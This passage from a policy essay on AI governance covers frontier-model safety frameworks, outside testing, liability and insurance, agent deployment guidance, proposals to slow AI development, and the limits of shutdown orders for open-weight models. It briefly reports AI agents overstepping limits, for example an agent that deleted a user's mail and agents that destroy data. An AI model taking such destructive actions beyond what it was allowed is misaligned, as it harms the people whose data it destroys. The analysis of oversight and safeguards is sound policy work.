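A threshold commitment is meant to work before something goes wrong, whereas reports and shutdown orders come afterward. The developer names a level of capability that would be dangerous and promises to put specific safeguards in place before exceeding it.

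California and New York have turned these promises into partial obligations. A large developer must publish a framework that defines its thresholds and describes its safeguards, and it must follow that framework. But the company chooses the thresholds, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws therefore enforce a promise only while the company keeps it in the framework. Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral promise to pause. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily prevent a release either. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" cyber rating and still launched it.

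The EU code requires more of its signatories, who must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess it again. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can ask them to restrict or withdraw one. This is probably the strongest standing power over such models anywhere, but the Commission needs enough staff to use it. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also assumed that the rules would bind only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations.

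Outside testing could show whether a developer has judged its own model fairly. California passed two laws on such testing in 2026, but neither requires developers to submit to it. According to Moses, SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. The governor's recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

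Whether a review comes before or after release matters more here than how long it takes. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report each took more than three months. If such a review had to be finished before release, a slow one would delay the product rather than the protection the review provides. Companies would then press testers to hurry, so the testers would need secure funding and a right to say that they haven't finished.

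Testing a model also misses much of what goes wrong in use. Under the code, developers should consider the software they can foresee others building around a model, but no one testing the model behind Yue's agent could have been expected to try it on her inbox.

### Liability and insurance

Liability law applies only after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can change what a company does beforehand. In the hospital example based on Choi's model, a rule making the hospital pay for all the harm from breaches instead of half would have prevented the harmful upgrade, and no regulator would have needed to understand the software.

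American legislators have mostly avoided liability rules for AI. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers dropped liability provisions from SB 53 and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, though it leaves their other legal rights intact. Under SB 813, a voluntary audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability, which gives companies a reason to be audited and to prefer a lenient auditor.

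The EU has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it could help someone whose agent destroyed family photographs. It doesn't cover the loss of business data or purely financial losses, the kinds of harm most office agents would cause.

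Responsibility for a loss is hardest to prove when an error has passed between agents. If a supplier's agent misstates a price, a broker's agent repeats it and a buyer's agent pays it, each company can blame the other two. Logs of what each agent sent would help a court divide the loss, so a legal duty to keep them may be as useful as a new right to sue.

Insurers could require precautions as a condition of cover, as fire insurers require sprinklers, without waiting for a statute. But they have trouble covering failures that are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss from its AI agents. It expects ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will receive more than 20 claims in only about one year in 600. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, it has a one-in-1,000 chance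 each year of owing $10 billion. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI losses from business policies. If exclusions become common, companies will bear more of their own losses, which should make the solvent ones more careful, but a small firm that can't pay will leave its victims uncompensated.

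### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

Small failures usually begin in an ordinary organisation that has given an agent too much access. The documents that address this setting most directly are voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment, name the people responsible, require human approval at important points, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. The Gradient Institute's work for Australia's industry department covers groups of agents in more detail. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative in February 2026 on standards for agents, including how to identify them and check their authority.

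This guidance would have helped Yue and probably Voroshilov's simulated asset manager, but nobody has to follow it. It can still gain some force, because a court may ask whether a company took the precautions normal in its industry, an insurer may require them, and a government department may refuse to buy from suppliers that don't take them. Procurement is perhaps the quickest of these routes, because a department can change its contracts without new legislation.

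### Proposals to slow development

If institutions can't respond faster, another option is to slow the changes they respond to. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, such as ways to check what other developers are doing. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

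Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation for the leading laboratories. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

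The waiting period would directly lengthen the interval between consequential changes, τ_capability. Whether 60 to 90 days is enough depends on what evaluators can do in that time. METR's two reviews took longer, though evaluators already working inside the company should be faster.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' December article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading companies can pay for evaluators and absorb delays more easily than a rival trying to catch up. But the plan would apply to those companies first, and a blocked training run would cost them a great deal. The charge is most serious if the companies also write the tests. California's recommendations would partly address it by having the state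 set the baseline standards.

Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

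Such an estimate depends heavily on its model of the race, but a small number is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors haven't agreed to wait. Gan's model of three labs gave a similar result, in which rivals slow only partly when one lab slows alone. The delay may still be worthwhile, because if Anthropic uses the six weeks to improve its controls, C_control for its own systems could rise noticeably while C_AI for the world hardly changes.

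Companies that try to slow AI development together face a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

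Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation. The suit may still discourage the private conversations companies would need to confirm that the others had stopped. A statutory waiting period would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the same law instead of making a deal.

Slowing AI development would do little to prevent the kinds of failures that have already occurred in ordinary deployments. Yue's agent deleted her mail using an existing model, and models already on sale would remain in use during any pause. A slowdown would mainly give institutions time to prepare for the next system.

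### Open-weight models and agents run by individuals

Almost every measure so far relies on a company being able to observe a model and switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs from downloaded copies and can't update or stop them, and users can remove the safeguards.

Some duties still apply when a developer publishes a model's weights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define deployment to include making a model available for copying, so a developer that releases the weights of a frontier model must publish a transparency report. The EU exempts open-source models from certain paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. After publication, the duties lose much of their effect. Under the EU code, the deadline for an incident report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, and with an open model it may learn this from the press. The code calls for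 signatories to follow police and media reports and to give users a way to report problems.

A shutdown order would accomplish even less. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, so it may not cover a company that only publishes weights. Even if it did, the company could shut down only its own servers, not those of others running the model.

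Thresholds based on training also become less useful with time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in a 2024 study that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations when a law passed would take 10²⁶ after eight months and 2.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. A small company could then publish an equally capable model without counting as a frontier developer under California or New York law. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. For such models, the law only encourages incident reports.

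Developers can reduce some risks before release. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. The resulting models resisted substantial attempts to train the knowledge back in, although they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. This method suits rare, specialised dangers, but it can't remove abilities such as deleting files or sending email, because agents need them to be useful.

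Open models also reduce some of the risks from shared systems. OpenAI changed the behaviour of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people within days, whereas someone running a downloaded model keeps the old version until they choose to replace it. Researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and a hospital that holds its own copy doesn't lose it when a supplier shuts down a service. A ban would give up these benefits and couldn't recall models people have already downloaded.

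Individuals are nearly as hard for the law to reach. The AI Act's duties for users don't cover personal, non-professional activity, and the AI Kill Switch Act exempts anyone who operates a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Regulators could hardly inspect every laptop with an agent on it, and most people wouldn't want them to. A company that hosts a model can suspend the account an agent uses, but only the owner can stop an agent that runs on a downloaded model.

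To do much harm, the owner's agent still has to act through other people's systems, by sending email, moving money, publishing posts or logging in to a service. The companies that run those systems can set limits without knowing which model the agent uses. Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening defences of this kind over restricting access to models. Legislators could require banks to delay unusual transfers, or email services to hold bulk deletions for a day before making them final. Such rules would bind identifiable companies, and the safeguards would work automatically, even for owners who had never read any guidance on agents. They would also delay people who really do want to delete a thousand messages.
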